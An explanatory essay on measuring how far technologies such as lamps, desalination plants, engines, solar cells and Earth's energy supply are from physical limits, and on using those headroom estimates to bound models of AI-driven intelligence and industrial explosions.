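# Estimating how far technologies are from physical limits, for use in models of AI takeoff and explosive growth

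## What physical headroom is and why growth forecasts need it

Physical headroom is the gap between what a technology does now and the best that the laws of physics allow. Measuring it means choosing a quantity, such as the useful work a machine gets from a joule of energy, and dividing the best possible value by the present one. The ratios are often enormous, so they are counted in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a machine that physics would allow to become a thousand times more efficient has 3 OOMs of headroom. One OOM is also about 3.3 doublings, and doublings are more convenient for estimating how long growth takes.

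Engineers have made such comparisons since 1824, when Sadi Carnot calculated the maximum work any heat engine can extract from a given flow of heat. Forecasters now use them in models of AI-driven growth. If AI systems come to do most research and robots most physical work, progress may become self-reinforcing, with better AI finding further improvements to AI and factories building more factories. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast and how far this goes. The simplest takeoff models have nothing that makes growth stop, and some produce infinite quantities by a definite date. The modeller therefore has to add a limit, and an estimate of headroom is one way to set it.

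### The feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems improve training algorithms, data and post-training techniques, and the improved systems then do the next round of research. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that each new chip computes more. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories to increase the number of chips. The loops take different amounts of time to complete. Training a new model takes months, though some adjustments to a finished model take much less. Manufacturing a new chip in large numbers takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Software work is also entirely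 virtual, so Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first and the chip production loop last.

The same logic holds for machines in general. Once robots can do the work of an industrial economy, a stock of mines, factories, power stations and robots can build another like it without waiting for new workers to grow up. An industrial explosion is the rapid growth in physical production that results.

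An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in its current sense, as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

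Adding up progress from several loops requires a common unit. Forecasters mostly use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. For training, it is the raw computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without any of the algorithmic advances (MacAskill and Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). A developer with ten times the chips, running algorithms that need a tenth of the computation for the same result, has a hundred times the effective compute. Multiplying factors means adding their orders of magnitude (OOMs), and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds the three loops this way to reach a total of roughly 23 OOMs on energy captured on Earth. The unit treats a tenfold better algorithm and a tenfold larger stock of chips as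 interchangeable, but they may not have the same effect on what the resulting systems can do.

### Why the equations run to infinity

If a stock K of factory machines produces new machines at a rate proportional to its size, then dK/dt = gK, and the stock grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / g. K eventually passes any given level, but it never becomes infinite in finite time.

Research can behave differently, because an improvement may also shorten the wait for the next one. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual derivation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. On a fixed amount of hardware C, the research labour that AI supplies is L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers. Economists who study innovation write the pace of progress as

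dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents the duplicated effort when many researchers work at once, and β, which is above 0, represents how ideas get harder to find. Replacing L with CA makes the right-hand side a constant times A^(1+λ−β). When λ exceeds β, that exponent is above 1, and each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before.

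Ord retells a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff in which AI makes computers faster and then runs on the faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, and the next half a year. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, because a series of times that shrink by a constant fraction has a finite sum. The curve of speed over time is a hyperbola, and the date at which it turns vertical is a mathematical singularity.

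In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) combine λ, β and an allowance for the computing that experiments need into a single number, r, the returns to software R&D. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates while r is above 1. If robots also improve the design of robots, the factory loop can likewise shift from steady exponential growth to accelerating growth.

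*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population left that curve decades before the predicted date, as birth rates fell, without coming near any physical limit on the number of people. The case discredits the forecast of infinite population, and it also shows that growth can fade with most of its physical headroom unused.

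Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* lists infinite output in finite time among the objections to models of explosive growth. Ord answers that probably nobody in the field believes output would become infinite. An exponential often describes the early part of an S-curve well, and a hyperbola might likewise fit AI progress over many orders of magnitude before some upper bound takes over. That seems right, but such a model is useful only to someone who can estimate roughly where the upper bound takes over.

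### A ceiling on a level and a floor on a doubling time

Physical limits constrain both how far growth can go and how fast. They set a maximum level for quantities such as computation per joule, captured sunlight, and effective compute, and a minimum doubling time. Knowing the maximum level does not tell us the minimum doubling time. For example, the total sunlight that reaches the Earth caps the solar power available on its surface, but does not determine whether an economy could reach that cap in ten years or a thousand.

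In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives an example of a floor on doubling time. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, it must run for ten days, its energy payback time, to yield the energy for another panel. A fleet of such panels can then grow by at most a tenth of its size per day, so its doubling time is at least about seven days (ten days times ln 2), even if nothing else limits panel production. An economy that depends on these panels cannot keep doubling faster than that, regardless of how many more doublings there is room for.

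For AI research, the nearest counterpart is what Ord calls the generation time, the time taken by one pass around the feedback loop. In the equation above, improvement is continuous, so each gain feeds into the next immediately. Real loops move in steps, because developers must finish training a model before it can help with its successor. Ord proves that if the steps have any minimum length, however short, there can be no singularity, because only finitely many steps fit before a given date and each adds a finite amount.

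A minimum generation time is a weaker constraint than a payback time, because it allows growth to keep accelerating indefinitely. If a step lasts three months and doubles capability, the doubling time is three months. If a later step of the same length multiplies capability by eight, the doubling time drops to one month. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, call a growth rate that rises without bound over time a Type I growth explosion, and infinite output by a finite date a Type II. A minimum generation time permits Type I but rules out Type II. A payback time caps the growth rate itself, because it limits how much each round of building can add.

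Ceilings also affect speed indirectly. As Davidson and colleagues point out, accelerating growth reaches a higher top speed when the ceiling is more distant, because it has longer to accelerate. In an invented example, a capability doubles in the first 12 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Without limits, it would become infinite after 120 months. The table shows what happens if growth instead stops abruptly at 2 or 12 OOMs above its starting level.

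| | 2 OOMs of room | 12 OOMs of room |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings available | 6.6 | 40 |
| Time to reach the ceiling | 60 months | 118 months |
| Length of the last doubling | 6.6 months | 6 days |
| Time to reach the ceiling if no doubling can take under a month | 60 months | 126 months |
| Length of the last doubling under that floor | 6.6 months | 1 month |

The two runs are identical for five years, so nobody measuring growth in the fourth year could tell from the curve which ceiling applied. The run with 2 OOMs of headroom then ends, with its growth rate not quite doubled. The other run covers ten more OOMs in slightly less time than the first two took, and its final growth rate is sixty times its initial one. If the doubling time cannot fall below one month, the short run is unchanged. The long run takes only eight months longer, but its peak growth rate falls to a fifth of what it would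 otherwise be.

Assuming that progress continues unslowed until it reaches a limit is too generous, since improvements probably get harder to find as the limit approaches. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that r falls by an equal amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so a process that starts with r at 1.5 stops accelerating once it has used a third of its headroom. If the headroom is 12 OOMs, progress accelerates for the first 4.

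Their ceiling is what modellers call an effective limit, the level at which improvement stops in the model, whether or not a physical law sets it. Modellers need this broader term for software. Davidson and Houlden observe that no program will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator, so some limit exists, but no known law gives its value. Growth may also stall well short of any limit. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns to research, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes such as long training runs that adding researchers does not speed up.

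### Who makes the estimates, and where they disagree

Much of the work on headroom for AI progress comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI and published the papers by Davidson and colleagues. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how much more efficient chips can become and how fast algorithms have improved. Binder works on energy and factories. The estimates are not independent, because Forethought takes its near-term figure for chips from Epoch, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Growth economists build the models of the whole economy that would include such limits.

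One dispute is over whether physical limits matter on the relevant timescale. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI accept that physical limits must eventually end growth, but judge them "very unlikely" to block explosive growth this century because present technology is so far from them. Forethought also puts the limits far away, but uses the distance as one of the main inputs to its forecasts because it determines how large and fast an explosion gets. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson conceded that the true uncertainty about software's limits is far wider than the range in the model, and that a wider range would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

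Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, but most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder interprets their view as an unstated forecast that full automation will not happen.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back the rest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, and total production stays finite even when the output of some tasks is infinite. For example, if total production is the harmonic mean of two tasks' outputs, and both start at 1, raising one to infinity only doubles the total. Their simulations do allow explosive growth, but after a delay of about 75 years, according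 to Princeton's (2026) summary.

Binder and the economists are partly answering different questions, since he assumes full automation and they model how slowly it might arrive. The importance of headroom depends on which of them is right. While weak links remain, they limit total output, and another 10 orders of magnitude of headroom in computing or energy would barely increase it.

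## Choosing a measure, a limit and a starting point

A headroom estimate is a single division, but two careful people can get answers for the same technology that differ by a factor of a million because they measured different things. If they choose the measure, limit and starting point in a fixed order and write down each choice, readers can see which choices made their estimates differ.

1. Fix a measure, with units. Nobody can calculate a limit for "better lighting", but lumens per watt has one.
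2. Choose the kind of limit. A fundamental limit follows from physical law whatever the design. A design family, such as lamps that use phosphors, has a lower limit of its own, and a practical limit also allows for reliability, speed and cost.
3. Find the present value, and record whether it describes the typical product or plant, the best one in use, or a laboratory record.
4. Compute log10(limit / present), which gives the headroom in OOMs, then repeat with the highest and lowest values that seem defensible. Where less is better, as with energy per tonne, turn the fraction over.
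5. Compare the limit with things that already exist, including living organisms. If one of them beats the supposed limit, the limit is wrong or belongs to a different task.

### A worked example: lighting

The usual measure for lamps is luminous efficacy, the lumens of light a lamp gives per watt of electricity. The lumen counts light according to how strongly the human eye responds to it. The eye responds most to green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres. One watt of that light is 683 lumens, so a lamp that turned all its electricity into it would reach 683 lumens per watt. A watt of red light from a helium-neon laser is only 160 lumens (Murphy 2013, *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*).

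Most lighting has to be white, and white light has a lower limit than green because it contains red and blue, to which the eye responds weakly. How much lower depends on how faithfully the lamp has to show colours. Murphy gets 251 lumens per watt for sunlight cut to the range from 400 to 700 nanometres. Cutting further, mostly into the red, raises this to about 310 before the light stops looking white. A warmer spectrum, like that of an incandescent bulb, allows about 370, with poorer colours. Murphy also cites a design that reaches 408 by mixing four exact wavelengths, though its colours become unacceptable if the brightness of each varies by around 10%. *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities* (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US Department of Energy, uses 414 for a lossless white source with reasonable colour.

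The limits for light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are lower still. Most white LEDs are blue LEDs with a phosphor coating that turns part of the blue light into yellow and red. Pattison and colleagues think these could in practice reach about 250 lumens per watt. Mixing light from separate red, green, blue and amber LEDs might reach 330, but in 2020 it reached only 138 because green and amber LEDs are still inefficient. A finished lamp is less efficient than the LEDs inside it, because its power supply and optics lose energy and LEDs become less efficient as they warm up. If each of these three losses were limited to 5%, the Department's goal, LEDs of 250 lumens per watt would make a lamp of 214.

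IEA's *The next wave of LED lighting* (2026) puts the average LED on sale at close to 100 lumens per watt and the best at up to 230. The table gives the headroom in OOMs from each of these starting points. The two lower rows include the losses of a finished lamp.

| Limit | Lumens per watt | From the average LED sold (100) | From the best on sale (230) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, no losses | 683 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
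| White light, no losses | 414 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Lamp with colour-mixed LEDs | 283 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Lamp with phosphor-coated LEDs | 214 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

For white light, the average lamp has about 0.6 OOMs of fundamental headroom, or 0.4 if the light must cover the full visible spectrum. A halogen lamp, at about 20 lumens per watt, had 1.3 OOMs.

More than half of that 0.6 is the gap between the average lamp and the best one, which buyers could close without any new invention but are closing slowly. In the European Union's product register, only 1% of light sources exceed 210 lumens per watt and more than half fall below 110, according to the International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* (2025). Isoardi and Dam-Hansen (2026), in *Market Trends over the last decade*, found that the average efficacy of new LED lamps in the register rose by 3 to 4 lumens per watt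 a year between 2021 and 2026. At that pace, the average lamp would take more than thirty years to match today's best. Forecasters should start from the best lamp when estimating what research could add, and from the average lamp when estimating how much electricity the world could save.

The negative number in the table comes from the existence check, which found that lamps already on sale beat the practical limit Pattison and colleagues set as a goal for 2050. The most likely reason is that Pattison and colleagues assessed LEDs at a standard electric current, and LEDs are more efficient at lower currents. A manufacturer can run each LED at a lower current by paying for more LEDs. Some of the excess may also be exaggeration, since suppliers enter their own figures in the European register, which Isoardi and Dam-Hansen call prone to overreporting. In 2010 the industry considered 200 lumens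 per watt the theoretical maximum for an LED of this class, according to LEDinside's *Cree Broke LED Efficacy Records with 231 Lumen Per Watt*, and the manufacturer Cree then passed it in the laboratory. Both of these limits were practical ones that depended on a particular way of building and running an LED, so exceeding them is not evidence against the limit of 414.

All of these estimates lie within one OOM of each other, but changing the measure changes the answer far more. People light rooms in order to see, yet most of the light never reaches an eye. Pattison and colleagues put the share that does at well under 1%, and cite an early estimate of one photon in a million for some indoor spaces. If the measure is light entering an eye per watt of electricity, an average lamp in those spaces has 6 more OOMs of headroom, for a total of 6.6 instead of 0.6.

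Most of that gap is out of reach for lamps. Closing it would take something like a headset that sends light straight into the pupil and leaves the room dark. Pattison and colleagues suggest a more modest improvement, to one photon in 500,000, which is a gain of 0.3 OOMs. Street lighting has already gained about that much, because LEDs can be aimed well enough to light a road with about half the total light of older lamps. Both 0.6 and 6.6 are correct, but using 6.6 as the room for improvement in lamps would make a growth model badly wrong.

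### The bandwidth studies

The US Department of Energy has applied a similar procedure to manufacturing in its "bandwidth studies". It began them in 2002, developed a consistent method from 2013, and has published studies of 16 sectors, including cement, glass, steel and paper. Each study gives four levels of energy use for the same output. "Current typical" is what plants use now. "State of the art" is what they would use with the best technology available anywhere. "Practical minimum" is what they would use if technologies now under development succeed, and "thermodynamic minimum" is the least energy the process could need under ideal conditions.

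The US Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Savings Opportunities* (2017) for seawater desalination shows how this works. American plants made 128 million cubic metres of drinking water a year from seawater, mostly by reverse osmosis, in which pumps force the water through a membrane that holds back the salt. Dividing the study's energy totals by that volume gives the energy per cubic metre. The study's percentages imply the thermodynamic minimum used here.

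| Level | Billion Btu a year | Kilowatt-hours per cubic metre | Headroom from current typical (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current typical | 1,632 | 3.7 | – |
| State of the art | 1,312 | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| Practical minimum | 768 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| Thermodynamic minimum | about 480 | 1.1 | 0.53 |

This is a good template for other headroom estimates because it makes analysts state their starting point and separates engineering judgement from physics. The Department's practical minimum ignores cost, which makes it more optimistic than a practical limit in the usual sense. But it is also pessimistic in counting only technologies that have been tested at least in a laboratory. The Department excluded fully batch reverse osmosis, a promising design, because it existed only in models. It labels everything between the practical and thermodynamic minimums "impractical", but expects further research to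 move the practical minimum. For a forecast in which AI does decades of research in a few years, a practical minimum from 2017 is probably too cautious, and the thermodynamic minimum is the safer limit on improvement.

The percentages can also mislead. The Department reports that the best available technology would bring "28% energy savings", but this is 28% of the gap between current use and the thermodynamic minimum, and the plants' energy use would fall by 20%.

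The ratio can't be used when the thermodynamic minimum is negative, meaning that an ideal process would release energy. The US Department of Energy's *Bandwidth Study on Energy Use and Potential Energy Saving Opportunities* (2017) for aluminium includes some processes like this. A negative ratio has no real logarithm, so the analyst has to report the gap in joules instead.

### Common errors

Many bad estimates compare a limit for one part of a system with a present value for another. The National Research Council, for example, traced the energy for an incandescent bulb back to the power station's fuel. About a third of the fuel's energy reaches the building as electricity, and only 1.3% ends up as light. Comparing that 1.3% with the efficiency of a perfect lamp, measured from the socket, overstates how much the lamp could improve by about 0.5 OOMs, because the 1.3% includes losses at the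 power station and in the grid. The mistake is easy to miss because the units match. Analysts can catch it by writing beside each number where the energy enters and where the product leaves. The Department drew different boundaries for each of the six lightweight materials in its series, so it warns readers not to compare the results directly.

Double counting is common where a technology improves in several ways at once. Murphy splits a lamp's efficacy into the share of electricity that becomes light and how well the eye responds to that light. Suppose a lamp gives 100 lumens per watt, and would give 300 if it turned all its electricity into light with the same spectrum. Eliminating the electrical waste would improve it threefold, and a better spectrum would improve it another 1.4-fold, bringing it to the white-light ceiling of 414. Multiplying the whole 4.1-fold gap by the threefold electrical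 gain counts that gain twice and gives 1,240 lumens per watt, well above the 683 for pure green light. Double counting in other technologies can be detected by applying all the claimed gains to today's product and checking whether the result exceeds the limit for the whole system. The bandwidth studies avoid one form of the error by counting only the most efficient of several technologies that would do the same job.

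A limit derived from a sound physical law can also be wrong if the task changes. The thermodynamic minimum for desalinating seawater is about 1.1 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, but American utilities use an average of 0.29 to supply fresh water from rivers and aquifers, which doesn't need desalinating. If the measure is energy per cubic metre of drinking water, the desalination minimum is not a true limit, because it is nearly four times what these utilities already use.

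Smaller mismatches are harder to see. The desalination study assumes that half of the seawater becomes drinking water for three of its four levels, but only 42% for the practical minimum. Taking less fresh water from the same seawater leaves a less salty brine and needs less energy per litre produced, so part of the apparent saving may come from an easier task.

### Designing what nobody can yet build

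Many of the technologies in takeoff models, such as factories that copy themselves, have no working example to check a limit against. An alternative is to design one on paper, using only well-understood physics and materials. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this exploratory engineering. LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* defines its goal as understanding what future manufacturing could produce, rather than making a product. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the resulting design as a lower bound on future capability. If the design is sound, the best possible machine performs at least that well, and at most as well as a fundamental limit allows.

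Rockets are the standard success. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out the speed v that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

v = u ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass of the rocket with its fuel and m₁ its mass without. Because of the logarithm, halving the exhaust speed squares the mass ratio. If a rocket with a good fuel must weigh 10 tonnes at launch for every tonne left at the end, one with half the exhaust speed must weigh 100. Forty-one years before the first rocket reached space, Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid hydrogen and oxygen could carry a rocket there but gunpowder could not.

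Denain and Ho's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) uses this story to argue for a new kind of exploratory engineering. Epoch AI published the essay, but it gives their own views, not Epoch's. They say forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. They propose choosing one technology, defining it concretely, stating assumptions about AI, and then estimating the time or resources such AI would need to develop it. The assumptions might cover how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they control. The only public example they know of is Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build.

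They answer three objections. One is that others have already done this. They reply that most existing work either forecasts GDP, which may reveal little about any given technology, or borrows growth rates from biology, such as the fruit fly's. They consider such biological comparisons weak evidence on their own.

A more serious objection is that the future is too uncertain for the exercise to teach us anything. Denain and Ho's counterexamples include Tsiolkovsky and Arthur C. Clarke, who described communication satellites about 19 years early. They admit that they selected these cases and that a full list of failures might look much worse. Drexler's own record is also a reason for caution. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that Drexler came last when seven futurists' predictions from 1995 were scored, having expected uploaded minds and working nanotechnological assemblers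 by 2026. Those were predictions of dates, and Denain and Ho argue that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than saying when it will arrive. This is a fair defence of exploratory engineering, but only a partial defence of their own proposal, which also involves estimating how long the AI would take.

The last objection is that nobody can model an intelligence far beyond our own. Denain and Ho answer that analysts can instead consider AIs that merely match top human experts. If a billion of these could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A finding that expert-level AIs would fail doesn't carry over in the same way, because a smarter system might succeed by a route the analyst never considered. Tsiolkovsky was right about gunpowder, for example, but engineers later put satellites into orbit with better solid fuels.

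## Energy conversion and energy supply

An economy can get more useful work by converting energy more efficiently or by collecting more of it. There is little room left to improve conversion. The best devices of 2026 are within about a factor of two of their limits, and replacing every machine in the world with a perfect one would cut energy demand only about ninefold. Supply can grow far more, because the Earth receives nearly 9,000 times as much power in sunlight as people use, and the Sun emits two billion times as much as reaches the Earth.

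### The limits on single devices

Carnot's limit applies to any engine that runs on heat. Heat Q from a source at absolute temperature T_H carries entropy Q / T_H. Total entropy cannot fall, so the engine has to pass at least that much entropy to its surroundings at the lower temperature T_C, which uses up Q × T_C / T_H of the heat. Only the rest can become work, so the highest possible efficiency is

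η = 1 − T_C / T_H

The Carnot limit on efficiency is 85% for a gas turbine that burns fuel at about 1,600 °C (1,873 K) in air at 15 °C (288 K). A heat pump is a heat engine run backwards, using work to move heat from a cold place to a warm one. By the same reasoning, it can deliver at most T_H / (T_H − T_C) units of heat per unit of electricity, where T_H and T_C are the absolute temperatures of the warm and cold places. This limit is 11 for heating water to 35 °C when the outside air is at 7 °C.

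Wind turbines have a limit named after the physicist Albert Betz. A turbine that took all the energy from the wind would stop the air behind it, and no more air could get through. Suppose the air leaves at a fraction b of its original speed. It crosses the rotor at the average of the two speeds, which reduces the flow to (1 + b) / 2 of what it would have been, and each kilogram gives up a share 1 − b² of its energy. The turbine therefore captures

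½ (1 + b)(1 − b²)

of the energy in the undisturbed wind. This is highest when b is one third, where it equals 16/27, or 59.3%.

In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser derived the efficiency limit for solar cells made of one semiconductor. A photon frees an electron only if it carries more than a certain energy, the band gap. Weaker photons pass through unused, and stronger ones lose their excess energy as heat. With a smaller band gap, the cell uses more photons but gets less energy from each. Some freed electrons also fall back and emit light, which no design can prevent, because anything that absorbs light also emits it. With the best band gap, a cell can convert at most 33.7% of the energy in ordinary sunlight into electricity. A tandem cell stacks two materials so that the upper one absorbs the more energetic photons and the lower one absorbs some of the rest, which raises the limit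 to about 46%.

| Device | Limit | Best in 2026 | Ratio | Headroom (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine with a steam turbine on its exhaust | 85% | 64% | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| Wind turbine | 59.3% | about 50% | 1.2 | 0.07 |
| Solar cell, one material | 33.7% | 29.1% | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Solar cell, two-material tandem | 46% | 35.5% | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Large electric motor | 100% | about 99% | 1.01 | 0.004 |
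| Heat pump, 7 °C to 35 °C | 11 | about 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.30 |

The solar values are laboratory records, and the others are rounded figures for the best machines in service. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) lists the record for a single material as 29.1%, for a gallium arsenide cell. Silicon, which nearly all commercial panels use, has reached 28.1%, according to pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026). The tandem record is 35.5%, reported by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi (PV Tech, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). LONGi had reached 33.9% in November 2023, so it has gained less than a percentage point a year.

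Record efficiencies are also lower for larger devices. pv magazine reports 35.2% for a tandem cell of one square centimetre, but 29.4% for a full-sized tandem panel. The silicon panel that LONGi launched commercially in 2026 is 25.2% efficient.

Most of these limits apply to only one kind of device, so a different kind could exceed them. A fuel cell turns fuel into electricity without first making heat, so Carnot's limit does not apply to it. A perfect one running on natural gas would convert nearly all of the fuel's energy. A solar cell with infinitely many layers could convert 68.7% of unconcentrated sunlight, and thermodynamics limits any device to converting about 93% of concentrated sunlight. Going from LONGi's commercial panel to 93% would be a 3.7-fold gain, or 0.57 OOMs, so even a complete change of technology would add less than one OOM.

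### The limit on all the world's machines together

In *Theoretical efficiency limits for energy conversion devices*, Cullen and Allwood (2010) calculated how much less energy the world would need if every conversion device reached its physical limit. They traced global energy flows from fuels through power stations, engines, motors, heaters and lamps, then calculated the least energy each type of device could need for its present output. They found an overall efficiency of 11%, so perfect devices would cut demand by almost 90%. That is 0.96 OOMs of headroom, far more than for any device in the table.

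Part of the difference arises because Cullen and Allwood start from the average device in use, including old cars and power stations. Losses also compound along a chain of conversions, such as the one from a power station's fuel to the light from a bulb.

The rest comes from measuring energy by the work it could do. A good gas boiler delivers 95% of its fuel's energy to a house as heat, but when it is 0 °C outside, an ideal engine could turn only 1 − 273/293, or 7%, of heat at 20 °C into work. Nearly all the energy in the gas could have become work, and an ideal heat pump driven by that work would have delivered about fifteen times as much heat as the boiler. This is also why heat pumps stand out in the table. In a thesis that Cullen supervised, Leonardo Paoli counted patents and found little innovation in heat pumps and air coolers compared with the energy they could save.

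The ninefold figure covers only the devices that convert energy. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* separates these from "passive systems", such as a building that holds heat or a car body that an engine pushes. A perfectly insulated house would need no heating, so the headroom for keeping people warm has no definite upper limit. As with light that enters the eye, the headroom depends on whether we measure the energy or the service. For a model whose variable is energy, one OOM is a generous allowance for better conversion.

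### How much power the Earth's sunlight could supply

About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives world energy use as 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts (TW). That sunlight is about 8,700 times current use, a gap of 3.9 OOMs. No one could collect all of it, and estimates of the usable part differ widely. Forethought expects that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. Binder calculates that panels on all land would supply 6,000 TW, about 330 times his figure of 18 TW for current use.

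Binder's number is easy to reproduce. A square metre at a sunny site receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night. A panel with an efficiency of 25% that loses a fifth of its output to dust, heat and wiring delivers 40 watts. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of land at 40 watts per square metre gives 6 PW. This is a little high, since it assumes that all land, including Antarctica, gets as much sun as a sunny site. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on the blog Do the Math, gets 7 PW by multiplying the 70% of sunlight that the Earth absorbs by the 28% of the globe that is land and a panel efficiency of 20%.

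The energy supply implied by Forethought's factor of 3,000 depends on which measure of current use it multiplies. World energy use of 18 or 20 TW is primary energy, which counts fuel before engines and power stations waste much of it. Multiplying 20 TW by 3,000 gives 60 PW. Binder's panels would reach only 20 PW even if they covered the oceans as well. To reach 60 PW, they would also have to deliver three times as much power per square metre, or about 60% of the light that falls on them. That efficiency is beyond any two-layer cell and close to the limit for a cell with infinitely many layers.

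If the factor of 3,000 applies to electricity instead, the total is much smaller. The world generates about 3.5 TW of electricity, and 3,000 times that is 10.5 PW. Binder's panels could supply this by covering all land and just under a third of the oceans. *The industrial explosion*, another Forethought analysis, similarly assumes that an automated economy might use 10 PW, or 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

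| Ceiling | Power (PW) | Times primary energy use (20 TW) | Times electricity use (3.5 TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | 173 | 8,700 | 49,000 |
| Forethought's 3,000, if it means primary energy | 60 | 3,000 | 17,000 |
| Forethought's 3,000, if it means electricity | 10.5 | 530 | 3,000 |
| *The industrial explosion* | 10 | 500 | 2,900 |
| *Galactic-Scale Energy*, all land | 7 | 350 | 2,000 |
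| Binder, all land | 6 | 300 | 1,700 |

Forethought's 3,000 is probably a multiple of current electricity use, because Forethought multiplies it by a hundredfold rise in the share of the world's electricity that AI chips use. If so, Binder's 6 PW is 1,700 times current electricity use, and the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two (0.25 OOMs), not by the apparent factor of nine.

For the economy as a whole, 6 PW of electricity would increase useful energy by between 300-fold and 1,700-fold, or 2.5 to 3.2 OOMs. The lower figure compares it with today's primary energy, which understates the gain because a joule of electricity in a motor does more useful work than a joule of petrol in an engine. The higher figure compares it with today's electricity, which overstates the gain because some of the new supply would have to replace fuel. How quickly panels could spread over the land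 depends on their energy payback time.

### Waste heat

Besides sunlight, Earth has a large potential source of energy in deuterium, a form of hydrogen that is present in all seawater and could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough to supply 15.8 trillion exajoules, which would last 25 billion years at the current rate of energy use. The heat released by fusion, rather than the supply of deuterium, would limit how much fusion power people could use.

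Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the part that does useful work. A car's motion turns into heat in its brakes and in the air, and a computer chip turns all its electricity into heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Because it radiates more when it is warmer, added heat raises the temperature until the outflow matches the inflow again. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, model this with a simple energy balance. With their values for the Earth, the warming in kelvins is

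ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q / 238)^¼ − 1]

Here 288 K is the Earth's present average surface temperature, 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, in watts per square metre, and Q is the added heat in the same units, averaged over the globe. At present Q is 0.04, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. By comparison, the greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre.

In this energy-balance model, using 85 times as much energy as today would add 1.7 PW of heat and warm the Earth by 1 K. Adding 10 PW would warm it by 6 K, and some ecological models suggest that warming of this size, if rapid, would be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. About 21 PW would warm it by 12 K, and heat stress could then make large regions uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. The real limits on energy use are probably lower, because the model leaves out climate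 feedbacks. When Balbi and Lingam tested it on a projection for industrial regions in 2100, it gave 0.36 K of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in detailed simulations.

Fission and fusion reach these ceilings sooner than solar power does. A reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and at 40% efficiency it adds 2.5 joules of heat to the Earth for every joule of electricity it generates. Sunlight that strikes a solar panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so the panel adds heat only to the extent that it absorbs light the surface beneath it would have reflected into space.

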